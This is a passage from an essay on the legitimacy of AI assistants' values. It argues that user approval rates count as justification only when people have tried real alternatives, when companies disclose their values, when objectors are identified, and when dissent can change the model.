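For their acceptance to justify an assistant's values, people would need to have tried real alternatives. If citizens of Arden used Brack's assistant for six months and still preferred their own, that preference would be stronger evidence than the original 85%. Six assistants that frame sick pay the same way would amount to one alternative, even if their makers compete fiercely. Models that communities build themselves could widen the choice if they are good enough that people want to use them.

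Companies would also have to disclose the values they build in. Published rules are a start, but they describe what a company intends, and the model may behave differently. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) suggests that companies publish a snapshot of how their model's answers compare with those of different populations, then work with the people affected so that others can contest the result. General terms aren't enough. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) shows that people define even an apparently shared value like truthfulness in conflicting ways. If 90% of users approve of a "truthful" assistant, they may each have a different kind of assistant in mind. A company would learn more by showing people two or three possible answers on sick pay, explaining which one it has chosen as the default and why, and asking what they think.

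Results on how many people accept an assistant's values should also show who objects. *Justice After Identity* warns that alignment itself can produce a consensus in which a single moderate answer hides several groups with incompatible values. If 85% of people approve, the other 15% could be mostly people who are too ill to work. Williams held that a state owes a justification to each person under its power, and by that standard the objections of the 15% matter more than the overall approval rate. Their objections are also stronger evidence than other people's approval, because they objected despite an influence that won over many others.

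Finally, dissent has to be able to change the model. Abiri's principle of contestation calls for accessible ways to complain, impartial review, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, is a private version of this. Abiri thinks such bodies can make moderation less arbitrary but can't justify the company's power to moderate in the first place. For that, Abiri wants binding public rules, made in institutions whose authority people already recognize. Anthropic promises to revise its constitution as it learns more, but the company still decides what counts as a mistake.

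Abiri also proposes that companies and regulators present their rules and reasons in forms that the local public finds familiar and credible. This principle needs more caution. Following it should raise legitimacy in the sociological sense, but if assistants have spent years teaching people which reasons sound credible, a company that appeals to those reasons will win acceptance easily. Better evidence that its values are justified would be a default answer that the company changed against its own wishes because outsiders objected and had the power to insist.
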